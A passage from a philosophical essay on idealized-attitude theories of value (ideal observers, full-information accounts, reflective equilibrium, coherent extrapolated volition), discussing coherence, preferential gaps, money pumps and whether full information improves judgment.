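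Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. They used an earlier experiment's finding that witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time, and estimated that witnesses pick out an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, confidence in the suspect's guilt then begins to fall after three unanimous identifications and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a Talmudic rule about the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court that heard most capital cases with 23 judges. The court had to acquit a defendant whom the judges unanimously found guilty.

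Another of their examples is a computer test for prime numbers. Each round of the test wrongly accepts a composite number with a probability of at most 1/4, so k rounds should bring the error down to 4⁻ᵏ. But if a flipped bit in the computer's memory makes the test accept everything with probability p, the chance of error is (1 − p)4⁻ᵏ + p. This is the denominator of the formula above with f = 1/4, and it never falls below p, however many rounds the computer runs.

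### What the result depends on

A smaller risk of a shared flaw makes agreement more valuable, but even a q of 1% cuts the ratio for four methods from 256 to about 36. For any values of h and f, the ratio cannot exceed 1/q, because the numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is at least q. When q is 1%, adding methods or making them more accurate therefore cannot raise the ratio above 100.

The ratio eventually falls only because h is less than 1. If working methods never missed a truth, every method would be certain to endorse a true claim, and the ratio would rise towards 1/q, which is 5 in the example. When q is very small, the ratio can keep rising as many methods are added before it starts to fall.

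The ratio in the example goes to 1 because the flaw is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. If the flaw were three times as likely when the claim is true, the ratio would approach 3. Gunn and colleagues make a similar point about a Roman pot of uncertain origin, where contaminated clay gives positive results on a test for British manufacture. If 80% of contaminated pots are British, many positive results bring the probability that the pot is British to 0.8 rather than 0.5.

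The example also assumes that the flaw is total. If a flawed method instead remains slightly sensitive to the truth, endorsing a true claim with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.9, the ratio rises to 3.8 with three methods, falls to 2.9 at around thirteen, and then rises without limit, because even weak evidence accumulates. A shared premise that still lets the truth affect the verdict somewhat is therefore less damaging than one that fixes the verdict.

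Philosophers of science disagree about how much support a conclusion gains when models that share assumptions agree on it, and the formula cannot resolve the dispute without a value for q. Knight and Leveson could count joint failures because they had a program they trusted to give the right answers. Idealized reflection has no comparable standard, so any estimate of q has to come from examining which premises the accounts share and how those premises could lead to the same false verdict.

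## The premise that ideal reasoning is coherent

Coherence is an obvious candidate for a premise that all the accounts share, because few people would defer to an observer who contradicted herself or take advice from an informed self with circular preferences. But philosophers and decision theorists use "coherence" for demands of very different strength, so two accounts that both require it may have less in common than they appear to.

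### Consistency, completeness and a utility function

The weakest demand is consistency, which means that ideal attitudes contain no contradictions. Someone who judges an act to be both right and wrong is inconsistent. So is someone who thinks that causing great suffering for a small benefit is wrong, that farming animals for food does this, and that farming animals for food is permissible. Any two of these judgments could be true together, but not all three.

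Preferences are neither true nor false, so they cannot contradict each other in quite the way beliefs can. The closest thing to a contradiction is a cycle, so preferences are consistent when they contain no cycles. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Behavioral economists can produce such cycles by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality.

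A stronger demand adds completeness, which means that ideal attitudes rank every pair of options. Given any X and Y, the person prefers X, prefers Y, or is indifferent, finding them exactly equally good. Completeness does not guarantee consistency, since the pizza eater ranks every pair of toppings and still has circular preferences.

The strongest demand is that a single utility function can express all of someone's preferences. Such a function u gives each option a number, so that X is at least as good as Y in her eyes exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y). When options involve chance, the number for a gamble has to be its expected utility,

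EU = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a function of this kind exists exactly when the person's preferences satisfy four axioms. One is completeness. Another is transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Independence requires that if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when both options carry the same added chance of some third outcome. Continuity rules out preferences that jump abruptly when a probability changes slightly.

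### What the definitions require

Firth requires very little coherence of his ideal observer, only that her reactions to the same act not vary from one occasion to the next. Taken literally, this allows an observer who both approves and disapproves of an act every time she considers it. Firth's analysis would then make the act both right and wrong, so it also needs consistency in the ordinary sense. It does not need completeness. On an analysis like Firth's, "this act is better than that one" would mean that any ideal observer would prefer the first act to the second. If ideal observers have no preference either way, both the sentence and its converse are false.

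Brandt's definition of a rational desire does not mention coherence. His therapy tests desires one at a time, so a woman might go through it and still want both to live near her parents and to work on another continent. Even circular preferences would count as rational if they survived the therapy. Vivid information might break up most cycles, but that is a prediction about psychology and not part of the definition.

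An account of someone's good is of little use unless it identifies which options would be best for her, and cyclic preferences can prevent this. If she prefers the second of three lives to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third, none of them is best. If her preferences contain no cycles, any finite set of options includes at least one to which she prefers no other. That is enough to advise her, even if she does not rank every pair. Some full-information theorists need more. Harsanyi's utilitarianism adds up people's utilities, so each person must have a utility function that represents her informed preferences.

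For reflective equilibrium, coherence means something different. In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) use the word for consistency plus mutual support. The judgments that torture is wrong and that people should keep their promises are consistent, but neither supports the other until someone finds a principle that explains both. They also argue that coherence is not sufficient for justification, because it can strengthen the credibility some judgments have independently but cannot create credibility from nothing. The principles must also have theoretical virtues such as simplicity and wide scope. Otherwise a person could reach equilibrium by declaring any coherent set of her judgments to be her theory. A computer model of the process has to weigh these virtues against fit with the judgments.

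A theory can have all this support and still imply that neither of two options is better. Beisbart and Brun mention determinacy as a virtue of moral theories, so reflection may lead someone to settle such cases. But determinacy is one virtue among several, and she may have to give up some of it to get a theory that is better in other ways.

Yudkowsky's position is less clear. In his 2004 essay, he calls self-contradiction within one person's extrapolated volition "muddle". His example is someone who would not want a banana tomorrow if she got one, but would complain indignantly if she didn't get one. Muddle reduces the influence of her wishes but does not disqualify them. If the AI finds too much muddle, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

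Years later, in a discussion of philosophers' ideal advisor theories, Yudkowsky made the much stronger claim that any rational agent needs a coherent utility function. He thought it would be hard to extract one from an accurate model of a messy human mind. For example, people feel a loss roughly twice as strongly as an equal gain, and they measure both relative to their current situation, so experimenters can lead them into circular preferences. Extrapolation would have to convert these reactions into evaluations of outcomes.

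Yet in 2008 Yudkowsky had denied that an extrapolated volition must be coherent, and had said that the AI should act only on the coherent parts. CEV can work on this weaker basis. Arbital suggests several ways to help the pizza eater, such as giving her whichever topping she would pick from all three at once, or asking what she would want after learning about her own cycle. It lists refusing to help her, on the grounds that she has no utility function, as one of the less helpful responses. The stronger claim therefore seems to come from Yudkowsky's general view of rational agents rather than from the definition of CEV.

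The "coherent" in CEV's name refers mainly to agreement between people. Yudkowsky defines it as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions that are neither muddled nor unpredictable on the point in question, with no strong disagreement to counter them. Two people who want opposite things lack this coherence, even if each has a flawless utility function. Agreement between people is still connected to coherence within each person, because a person's wishes get less weight when they are muddled.

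Christiano's formalization builds in a utility function, since the modelled person has to output one. If her considered view is that two possible worlds cannot be ranked, she cannot say so in her answer.

### A career in law or in music

Suppose a woman has an offer from a law firm, at a salary of $90,000, and another from an orchestra. After much thought she ranks neither career above the other. The firm then lowers its offer to $89,000. She prefers the law job at the higher salary, but she still ranks neither career above the other. If she had been indifferent between the original offers, the pay cut should have made her prefer the orchestra, just as one extra dollar would decide between two envelopes that each hold $10.

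L and L⁻ are the law job at the higher and lower salaries, and M is the orchestra job. No utility function can represent her preferences. If one did, it would have to give L and M the same number, because she prefers neither, and L⁻ and M the same number for the same reason. Then L and L⁻ would also have the same number, but she prefers L to L⁻, so L must have the higher one. She has what decision theorists call a preferential gap between law and music, and completeness rules out such gaps.

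Her preferences are still consistent, and a pair of utility functions can describe them. One puts more weight on security and gives L, L⁻ and M the values 10, 9 and 5. The other puts more weight on self-expression and gives them 5, 4 and 10. She prefers one option to another only when both functions give it the higher value. Either function alone would complete her ranking without changing any preference she already has. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, report that many decision theorists reject completeness as a requirement of rationality and ask only that preferences have some coherent completion, as hers do.

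The choice she has to make may not reveal a ranking, contrary to what a defender of completeness may say. She may toss a coin, and people do that both when they find options equal and when they cannot compare them. The change in salary is a better test because it separates these two cases.

More plausibly, she has not finished thinking, and ideal reflection would fill the gap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments, published in 2019 and 2023, in which people had incomplete preferences. Because these experiments studied actual people, they cannot settle what ideal reflection would do. But given these results, anyone who assumes that ideal preferences are complete needs a reason to think that reflection would fill every gap. In another of the paper's examples, a person must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but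 no political freedom. This person might come to understand both lives very well and still have no common scale on which to compare them.

### The money pump and how to avoid it

The best-known argument that ideal preferences must be coherent is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by her own standards. It works well against cyclic preferences. The pizza eater prefers mushrooms to onions, pineapple to mushrooms, and onions to pineapple. She starts with an onion slice and pays a cent for each swap, first to mushrooms, then to pineapple, then back to onions. She now has the slice she began with and three cents less. To avoid the loss, she would have to refuse at least one trade for a slice she prefers.

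According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the most extensive set of money-pump arguments is by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), who argues for completeness and then uses it in his arguments for the other three axioms. Much therefore depends on whether a money pump works against someone with a gap. For the woman with two job offers, it would run as follows:

1. She holds the law offer at $90,000 and can exchange it for the orchestra job. She does not prefer law, so she may exchange it.
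2. The firm then offers her the law job again, at $89,000, in exchange for the orchestra job. She does not prefer music to this either, so she may exchange again.
3. She now has a law job at $89,000, although she could have had the same job at $90,000 by refusing the first exchange.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that her preferences permit both exchanges but do not require either. She can protect herself by never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. After giving up the law job at $90,000, she will not accept it at $89,000, so she keeps the orchestra job. This is consistent with her preferences, because she never preferred the lower-paid law job to the orchestra job.

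The policy won't require her to act against her preferences in other series of offers, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can think ahead. Suppose she turns down A and must then choose between B and C. She likes B less than A, so the policy requires her to choose C. This goes against her preferences only if she likes C less than B. But in that case, by transitivity, she also likes C less than A. Both later options are then worse than A, so she would not have turned A down if she had seen them coming. An idealized person should find it easier than anyone to know which offers are coming and to think ahead.

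The policy also leaves her ranking incomplete, since she can make opposite choices between the same two options depending on what she has turned down before. In the example she ends up choosing the orchestra over the law job at $89,000, but this doesn't show that she prefers music. If she had earlier turned down a slightly better orchestra job, the policy would have ruled out the ordinary one, and she would have taken the law job at $89,000.

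Gustafsson's argument relies on a principle that rules out this dependence on the past. Roughly, it requires rational choice to depend only on what is still available, so a friend who has the same preferences but never had the $90,000 offer should be free to make exactly the same choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think Thornley's reply, which Petersen (2023) developed into a formal rule of choice, strongly challenges the principle. They seem right, at least if the point of coherence is to avoid losses. The woman's history affects her choice only where her preferences leave it open, and taking it into account causes her no loss.

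Thornley asked whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, and he took no position on whether rationality requires them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues drew the further conclusion that it does not.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* treats coherence arguments as descriptions of incentives. An incoherent agent has an incentive to reform its own preferences, its makers have an incentive to produce something more coherent, and coherent agents have some advantage in competition. During a long reflection, a person might well get rid of cycles in her preferences because they lead to losses. But she loses nothing by having a gap in her preferences if she follows Thornley's policy, so this incentive gives little reason to expect her to fill it.

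Completing a ranking can also require too much computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Camara (2022) that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that satisfy the axioms. This is a serious difficulty for real people and machines, but it matters less for idealized ones, since Yudkowsky and Christiano both assume they have far more capacity for thought than anyone has.

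### Whether coherence favors particular values

These requirements do not make an ideal agent kind. Suppose an agent's utility for a possible world is the number of hours of suffering in it. This agent prefers an even chance of 1,000 hours or none to a certainty of 400, because the gamble has an expected total of 500. It ranks every pair of worlds, has no cyclic preferences, and is not vulnerable to money pumps. More generally, if a utility function u represents preferences that satisfy the four axioms, then −u represents the reversed preferences, which also satisfy them, so the axioms are as consistent with preferring more suffering as with preferring less.

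Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe expected utility theory as an account of instrumental rationality, which concerns how to satisfy preferences and leaves open where they should come from. The theory gives no guidance, for example, on why or how to value human and animal lives. It may not even restrict behavior much, because an agent that does nothing also maximizes some utility function.

Consistency is just as neutral. The person with three conflicting judgments about farming animals has to give one up, but giving up any of the three would make her consistent. She could decide that farming animals for food is wrong, that its benefits are not small after all, or that causing great suffering for a small benefit is sometimes permissible.

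A shared requirement of coherence is thus unlikely to explain why several accounts would agree on a question such as whether people may raise animals for food. It could explain agreement about whether values are commensurable, meaning that people can weigh them on a common scale, because completeness is not neutral on that question. If several accounts all required a utility function and all implied that two lives can always be ranked, their agreement would be no evidence for that conclusion, because each account would have assumed it.

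Recent criticism of utility-based models gives reasons to doubt this assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people first evaluate options under separate concepts, such as helpfulness or beauty, then combine these evaluations where they can, and finally decide. Combining them may leave some pairs of options unranked. A utility function omits the reasons for a person's trade-offs and ranks even the pairs that the person left open. An AI that used one might steer people into the careers its function rated highest, even though they had not formed a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that utility functions are useful because they are compact, and that they may approximate human preferences. But an approximation's usefulness does not justify making it part of the definition of an ideal.

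Other parts of the ideal are more open to the charge of bias. Ideal observer theorists can exclude the lover of suffering by requiring traits besides coherence, but critics then object that some of these traits are moral values presented as rationality. Dispassion is the clearest case. A mother may believe that she owes more to her own child than to a stranger's, and that her love helps her see this. Firth's observer has no such love, so Firth excludes what the mother takes to be her best evidence before asking how the observer would react. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues instead that an ideal moral reaction has to come from a passionate being, because passion motivates action and keeps ethical decisions within human grasp. Both passionate and dispassionate observers could be perfectly consistent.

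Daniels made a similar objection to one of Rawls's filters, which excludes judgments people make when upset. Beisbart and Brun report his complaint that such filters beg moral questions. A person who is upset because she has just watched a guard beat a prisoner may judge the guard's conduct more accurately than a calm bystander.

Some of the values in CEV are explicit. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include social life partly to capture forces "contributing to niceness". He also imagines that Fred, from the diamond example, wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky prioritizes the belief and the hope, and leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Extrapolating Fred's hatred instead, until he lost his scruples, might produce an equally consistent person. Arbital concedes that giving people more self-control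 raises the question of which parts of the self should control the others.

A defender of Firth could reply that dispassion is a psychological trait, definable without moral words, and that people already demand it when they keep a victim's brother off the jury. This reply answers the complaint that the definition is circular, but it does less to establish neutrality, since people want impartial juries largely because they think trials should be fair.

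Beisbart and Brun have a better reply on behalf of reflective equilibrium. They leave Rawls's filters out of its definition, so whether being upset distorts someone's judgment becomes a substantive question for a background theory about moral intuitions, which she can also revise as she reflects. Values still influence the result, but they come from the person reflecting, not the philosopher who defined the procedure. A defender of CEV can similarly say that Fred's hatred should be discounted because he himself wishes to be free of it. The drawback is that, by the same reasoning, someone who wished to be crueler would become crueler when extrapolated.

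Brandt's value-free therapy comes closest to neutrality, but it commits him to counting a desire to see others suffer as rational if that desire survives the therapy. Campbell (2018), by contrast, defines moral value through the response of a spectator who is informed, rational, benevolent and otherwise minimal. Campbell lists benevolence as a separate trait rather than relying on rationality to supply it, which avoids the charge of disguising a value as rationality. However, anyone who doubts that benevolence should have this role will not find the spectator's response authoritative.

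### What all four accounts share

The four accounts share only a requirement of consistency, and some don't apply it to all of a person's attitudes. Firth's analysis requires an observer without contradictory reactions, and reflective equilibrium excludes contradictions by definition. A full-information account like Brandt's allows some conflict between desires, but preferences among the options at issue must not form a cycle, or there may be no best option to report. CEV requires consistency only on the matters where the AI is to act.

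None of the four accounts requires completeness by definition, so the woman with two job offers could be an ideal reasoner on any of them. The demand for a utility function comes from two particular versions, Harsanyi's utilitarianism and Christiano's formalization, and from Yudkowsky's wider view of rational agents. If a verdict depends on every pair of options having a ranking, agreement among Harsanyi, Christiano and Yudkowsky would come partly from a premise that Firth and Brandt do not need.

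## The premise that more information improves judgment

The accounts also appear to agree on the need for better information. Almost every account that defines value through idealized attitudes requires full information, or at least much more than anyone has. The reason seems to be shown by the thirsty person who wants to drink from her glass until she learns that it holds poison.

Loeb thinks full-information theories of a person's good have survived much clever criticism partly because they combine two powerful intuitions. The motivational intuition is that what is good for someone must connect with what can move her, so a life that would leave her cold however well she understood it is not good for her. The epistemic intuition is that people judge their own good better when they know more. A theory that equates a person's good with her informed desires appears to satisfy both, because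 the desires are hers and the information is true. But learning can also change what moves her, and then it is doubtful whether her new desires connect with her present concerns.

The premise that more information improves judgment contains four separate claims:

- A single mind can have full information about the acts or lives it is judging.
- A philosopher can say what full information is without relying on values.
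- The order in which a person acquires the information makes no difference to her final attitudes.
- Attitudes formed with full information have more authority than the ones they replace.

A full-information account of someone's good needs all four assumptions. If no mind could have the information, there might be no fact about what she would want if she had it. If the description relies on values, the account assumes part of what it should explain. If the order in which she gets the information matters, she has several sets of informed desires instead of one. And if informed attitudes have no special authority, she could not learn what to aim at even from a perfect description of them.

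### Living every life

Sobel, who later defended the practice of idealizing desires, first became known in this debate as a critic. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, a pseudonymous co-author, summarize his reasoning in a post on the forum LessWrong. Applied to a woman choosing between life in a convent and life as a trader, it runs as follows:

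1. To rank the two lives correctly, her informed self must know what each would be like for her.
2. For some lives, no description can supply this knowledge. She has to live them.
3. Living one life can prevent her from experiencing another without bias. If she enters the convent after twenty years of trading, she learns what convent life is like for a former trader.
4. She could avoid this by forgetting each life before she begins the next. But while she is living either one, she knows nothing of the other and cannot compare them.
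5. At the end she gets all her memories back. Suddenly remembering the convent, from a perspective that also includes the trading floor, may be very unlike living there, so she may still misjudge it.

Sobel also worried that becoming fully informed might drive her insane. Requiring the ideal self to be sane may not help, because any version of her similar enough to set the standard for her good might go mad. Even a sane, informed self would change over time. At thirty she might recommend life in a convent, and at sixty a career as a trader, and treating her advice at either age as authoritative looks arbitrary. In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Baker mentions a further objection from both Sobel and Rosati, that someone who knows everything cannot know what it is like to be surprised, and so does not know everything.

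Rosati argued from the way a choice of life changes the person who makes it. Choosing between religious and secular life, or between the arts and business, means comparing the loves, hates, pleasures and pains of the different people one would become. Norlin contrasts this with choosing ice cream, since eating licorice instead of peach does not give anyone new tastes. But someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is deciding whether to cultivate certain sensibilities or stifle them, and a person normally needs to have the right sensibilities already to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

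Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that imagining this advisor leads to vexing problems, but not that the advisor is impossible. Beaulieu (1997), in a thesis on Rosati's arguments, replies that an advisor with a good enough memory could appreciate the different viewpoints. People do something like this when they remember how much a lost toy mattered to them at the age of five, without wanting the toy back. Sobel warns in his last step that such memories may only faintly reproduce the original grief. The advisor would have to know how far her present perspective distorts each memory and correct for it, which would be hard but does not seem incoherent.

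Another reply rejects the second step. In a 2006 dissertation, Anton Tupa argued that an advisor can assess a life without taking up the viewpoint of the person who leads it, because she can rely on propositional knowledge, or knowledge of facts that can be stated in sentences. This works for small choices. A woman who has never tasted pineapple can act on the advice of a friend who knows her tastes and tells her she would love it. With whole lives, the corresponding facts may not show which life is better. Suppose the woman would love her life whether she became a nun or a trader, but in either life would pity the self who had chosen the other. An advisor who knows all this still has to decide which self's judgment to adopt.

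*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* proposes a more radical solution, which is to judge how good each life is for someone by how she feels about it while leading it, rather than by her preferences between the two lives. Nobody then has to occupy a standpoint outside both lives, but someone still has to compare the nun's contentment with the trader's, which is about as hard as comparing the contentment of two different people. The proposal also abandons the full-information account, because the informed person's preference no longer determines which life is better for her.

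### A parliament and an abstract model

Muehlhauser and crazy88 think some objections that would refute a definition of a person's good don't refute CEV. A definition has to give the right answer in every case, including for pairs of lives that nobody can compare, but an AI that uses extrapolation to estimate someone's good can make some mistakes as long as the result is good enough.

Bostrom's parliament, which Arbital mentions as a way to combine different people's views, has also been applied within a single person. An AI simulates many versions of that person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths, and some of these versions then vote and trade with one another. Each version lives only one life, so none needs amnesia. Because the versions settle their disagreements by voting and trading, no one has to pick a single moment in her life as authoritative.

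Muehlhauser and crazy88 acknowledge that the parliament also has problems. No member has the experience to compare her life with all the others, so members may overvalue or undervalue what they know. If most of the possible lives would drive the woman insane, choosing members at random would produce an insane majority. Accurate simulations might also be people, to whom the AI's makers would have obligations.

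Using a parliament also means giving up the claim that one mind can have full information. A full-information account of one person's good then needs a rule for combining views, which it normally doesn't, and the choice of rule may affect the verdict. Few philosophers think that a vote among different people solves the problem of comparing their well-being, and it is unclear why a vote among versions of one person would do better.

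In a comment on the post by Muehlhauser and crazy88, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could assess the possible lives without anyone having to live them. The AI would build an abstract model of how a person makes decisions, derive a coherent set of values from it, and use those values to assess a model of each life. This process involves no forgetting, so it avoids the difficulties with amnesia. Yudkowsky also had a moral reason for wanting the model to be abstract, since simulating the lives in full detail could create people merely to decide whether to create them.

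He also doubted that the best judge of a life is always someone who has led it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was a great idea, but he did not want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. He thought the AI should instead evaluate the future experience by his current values, including what they implied about satisfying desires he did not yet have.

Yudkowsky has a good answer to Sobel, but it requires him to deny that attitudes formed through complete acquaintance always have more authority. Without that assumption, the evaluator does not need to live each life. Yudkowsky also admitted that he had no good idea how an evaluator with no conscious experiences could have values about them.

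### An agent who already knows what she will do

Complete information about ordinary facts can cause trouble too, because a person's own future actions are among the facts. Baker argues that a perfectly rational and omniscient agent is impossible. In its simplest form, the argument has three premises:

1. A perfectly rational agent who knows that she will do something cannot deliberate about whether to do it.
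2. For any perfectly rational agent, there is some possible action about which she can deliberate.
3. An omniscient agent knows, for every possible action, whether she will do it.

People often know what they will do because they have decided to do it, so Baker restricts the premise about knowledge to knowledge from other sources, such as a brain scan or an infallible oracle. Even then, ordinary knowledge leaves some room for doubt. A writer may know from experience that he will not finish a paper without a deadline, and still sensibly consider whether to finish it, because this time might be different. Baker therefore restricts the premise further, to certainty, and argues that an omniscient agent would be certain of everything she knew.

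One of his reasons is that small doubts accumulate. Someone who gave each of 10,000 independent truths a probability of 0.999 would have to give their conjunction a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. That is far too low for her to know the conjunction, but an omniscient agent would know it because it is true.

The philosopher David Hunt had objected that arguments like this confuse "I will do it" with "I cannot avoid doing it". Baker replies that the second does follow from the first for an omniscient agent, because the agent cannot revise a certainty by an act of will and cannot rationally decide against what she is certain she will do. If p is the proposition that she does A, and □p means that p is true in every future she has the power to bring about, then p → □p holds for her, although it does not hold for people with ordinary knowledge.

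A defender could deny that a perfect agent needs to deliberate. Railton has described conscious deliberation as a failsafe that corrects people's unreflective dispositions when they go wrong, and a perfect agent's dispositions never go wrong. Baker thinks this defense is unavailable to his main target, Michael Smith, whose theory explains all reasons for action through an ideal agent. On one version of Smith's view, desires are rational only if they survive informed critical reflection, and such reflection largely consists of deliberation. Baker concedes that a view like Brandt's might escape the objection, because Brandt's therapy only tests which desires survive exposure to the facts. But then the facts affect desires only causally, and it is not obvious why this effect counts as a rational improvement.

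Baker takes no position on narrower theories such as Firth's account of morality and Railton's account of a person's good. The argument seems to have little force against Firth's account, because his observer only has to react to acts. Railton's account is more vulnerable, because the informed self has to work out what to want for her actual self, and if she is omniscient, she already knows what she will conclude. The obvious remedy is to withhold that knowledge from her, along with everything from which she could infer it, including a great deal about her own brain. She would no longer be omniscient, but she could still know what each life would be like, and an account of a person's good requires her to know little else.

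### Describing the information without values

A theory that withholds facts from the ideal person needs a rule about which facts matter. The natural rule is that she knows everything relevant and can ignore, for example, the number of grains of sand on a distant beach. But Baker points out that a theory that explains reasons through ideal choices cannot use "relevant" to mean "bearing on what she has reason to do" without being circular. Requiring her to know all facts avoids this problem, but she would need a memory vastly larger than any human's.

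Smith at first used a test from Bernard Williams, under which a fact is relevant if learning it would change what the person is disposed to do, given her existing desires. This test is psychological and doesn't rely on any values. Its weakness is that it counts every truth that would move her as relevant, including any that might do so in ways that look more like manipulation than learning.

Vividness is harder to define neutrally. Someone who pictures a slaughterhouse for a minute and someone who pictures it every day for a month may know the same facts and feel very differently about them. Their feelings may also depend on whether they picture it from the position of the pig, the worker or the family at dinner. Firth's observer has to picture all these positions equally vividly, which already assumes that the pig's experience should be considered, and some people would deny that.

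Even requiring only that people be informed overrides the wishes of those who do not want to be. Suppose a woman believes a comforting falsehood about her late father and would prefer never to learn the truth. On a full-information account, what counts is what she would want after learning it. That may be the right policy, but it puts knowledge ahead of her desire not to know, without asking her.

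### Whether order matters

For beliefs about facts, probability theory gives a reason to think that order is unimportant. A person who revises her probabilities by the standard rule ends up with the same probability for a hypothesis h whichever of two pieces of evidence she learns first, because

P(h | e₁ and e₂) = P(h | e₂ and e₁).

No comparable theorem covers desires. If T₁ and T₂ are the changes that two experiences make to a person's attitudes a, order is unimportant only if

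T₂(T₁(a)) = T₁(T₂(a)),

and the convent and the trading floor look like a counterexample.

In his later defense of idealization, Sobel discusses how experimenters can find out which ice cream someone likes best while controlling for the order in which she tastes the flavors. They can cleanse her palate between flavors, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the sequence so that a trace of toothpaste does not always spoil the same flavor. Because tasting ice cream hardly changes the taster, they can compare sequences, measure the effect of order and remove it from the result.

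A person could experience ten lives in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders, and each order might produce a different person. Averaging these people's preferences might give a ranking that none of them held. A full-information account could still rely on comparisons that came out the same in every order, though nobody knows how many there would be.

### A novel and a pleasure machine

Even if someone could have full information, describe it neutrally and acquire it in any order, she might wonder why she should defer to the attitudes it produced. The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2005 that theories like Railton's provide no good reason to do so. Charging a watch makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch, and a charged watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be correct, and there would no longer be this reason to charge it.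 Improving someone's information would likewise make sense if her desires tracked an independent good, but on these theories her desires make things good for her.

Sobel replies that information brings a person's idea of an option closer to what the option is really like. A taster's preference makes a flavor her favorite, but it still makes sense for her to cleanse her palate first, because otherwise she would be responding partly to toothpaste. He adds that anyone who wanted to rig a theory to produce conventional answers would be unlikely to choose an ideal whose verdicts are so hard to discover.

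In his reply, Sobel explains well why desires should respond to their real objects. The reply is less convincing when learning about an object also gives someone a new standard for judging it, as happens in two cases from the debate about idealization.

One difficult case for the premise that more information improves judgment is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If full information includes the novel, her informed attitudes are an egoist's. Excluding the novel requires a justification, and the usual grounds for distrusting a book are missing. She can predict that she would call the change an insight after reading it, but she cannot tell from this whether she would be right.

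One possible test for brainwashing is whether the method of persuasion would have worked with any content. An orator who could convince an audience of anything deserves suspicion. The novel passes this test because it persuades through what it says about selfish and unselfish lives. But the test casts doubt on people's love for their families and home towns, since most people would have grown just as attached to a different family or town. Anyone who distrusts the novel and trusts family love would therefore think the test gives the wrong result in both cases.

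The other case is a machine that produces bliss by sending the brain strong reward signals, of the same kind as those from travel, good food or romantic love. People who spend time in it regularly come to see this bliss as the highest good. A woman who now cares more about other things than pleasure learns that she would come to agree. By Mill's test of competent judges, the machine seems better, because the people who know both ways of living prefer it. Yudkowsky's remark about heroin suggests that their preference should not count, although the machine's users could reply that she is missing something valuable and does not know it.

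A report could avoid this problem by describing what using the machine feels like and how its users react, without changing her values. But knowing how good something feels may consist partly in being drawn to it, in which case the report omits some of the information. If it omits nothing, then the vivid acquaintance that Sidgwick and Firth require adds no knowledge and only influences her desires further.

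The poisoned glass example avoids this difficulty. The thirsty person wants to stay alive both before and after she learns what is in the glass, and the information corrects a mistake about how to do so. The novel and the machine, however, change what someone wants for its own sake. Many defenders of idealization agree with Hume that facts alone cannot determine what to want for its own sake. If the facts a person already knows cannot determine this, it seems that a complete set of facts could not either. Loeb's two intuitions also conflict in the case of the novel. The epistemic intuition favors reading it, while the motivational intuition gives the altruist little reason to care what an egoist who shares her past would want.

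A full-information theorist can accept that the altruist would be better off as an egoist, or that the machine would be good for the woman who resists it. That position is consistent, but examples like the poisoned glass do not support it.

### How far the premise reaches

Brandt's account requires much less information than Sidgwick's or Railton's, and Murphy (1999) suggests that a theory with a more modest requirement might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Norlin similarly thinks Rosati might accept an account on which a person knows everything she is capable of knowing. These limits make the ideal easier to attain, but Loeb objects that limiting the information to the science of a person's day would make what is good for her implausibly relative. Lemons would then not have been good for a sailor with scurvy until someone discovered that they cure it.

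Wide reflective equilibrium requires exposure to the plausible moral principles and the arguments for them. This may be a weaker demand than full information, because a person can consider an argument for convent life without entering a convent. Sobel's difficulty about living several lives therefore has little force here. An argument can still affect someone in the way the novel does, but her existing judgments remain part of the process, and she may reject an argument because it would make her an egoist. A full-information account doesn't let her reject it on that ground, since all that matters is what she wants once she has the information. Whether she would reject the argument may depend on which arguments she met first.

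The person in Christiano's model has whatever information she was given at the start or can work out. CEV's phrase "knew more" leaves the amount open, although Arbital's version specifies everything the AI knows. In the position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that developers should train AI to meet standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness regardless of people's preferences. They say that accuracy and competence are "presupposed by the extrapolation operator itself", because CEV is based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

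That seems right as a reading of CEV, but it supports only a modest version of the premise. Kazeev and Phan defend their standards as preconditions for achieving almost any set of goals, and call this an objectivity of means, not of ends. Accuracy in their sense would stop someone from drinking poison, but it would not tell the altruist whether to trust the novel's effect on her. Accuracy is not always useful even as a means, since they note that inflated confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to keep to it.

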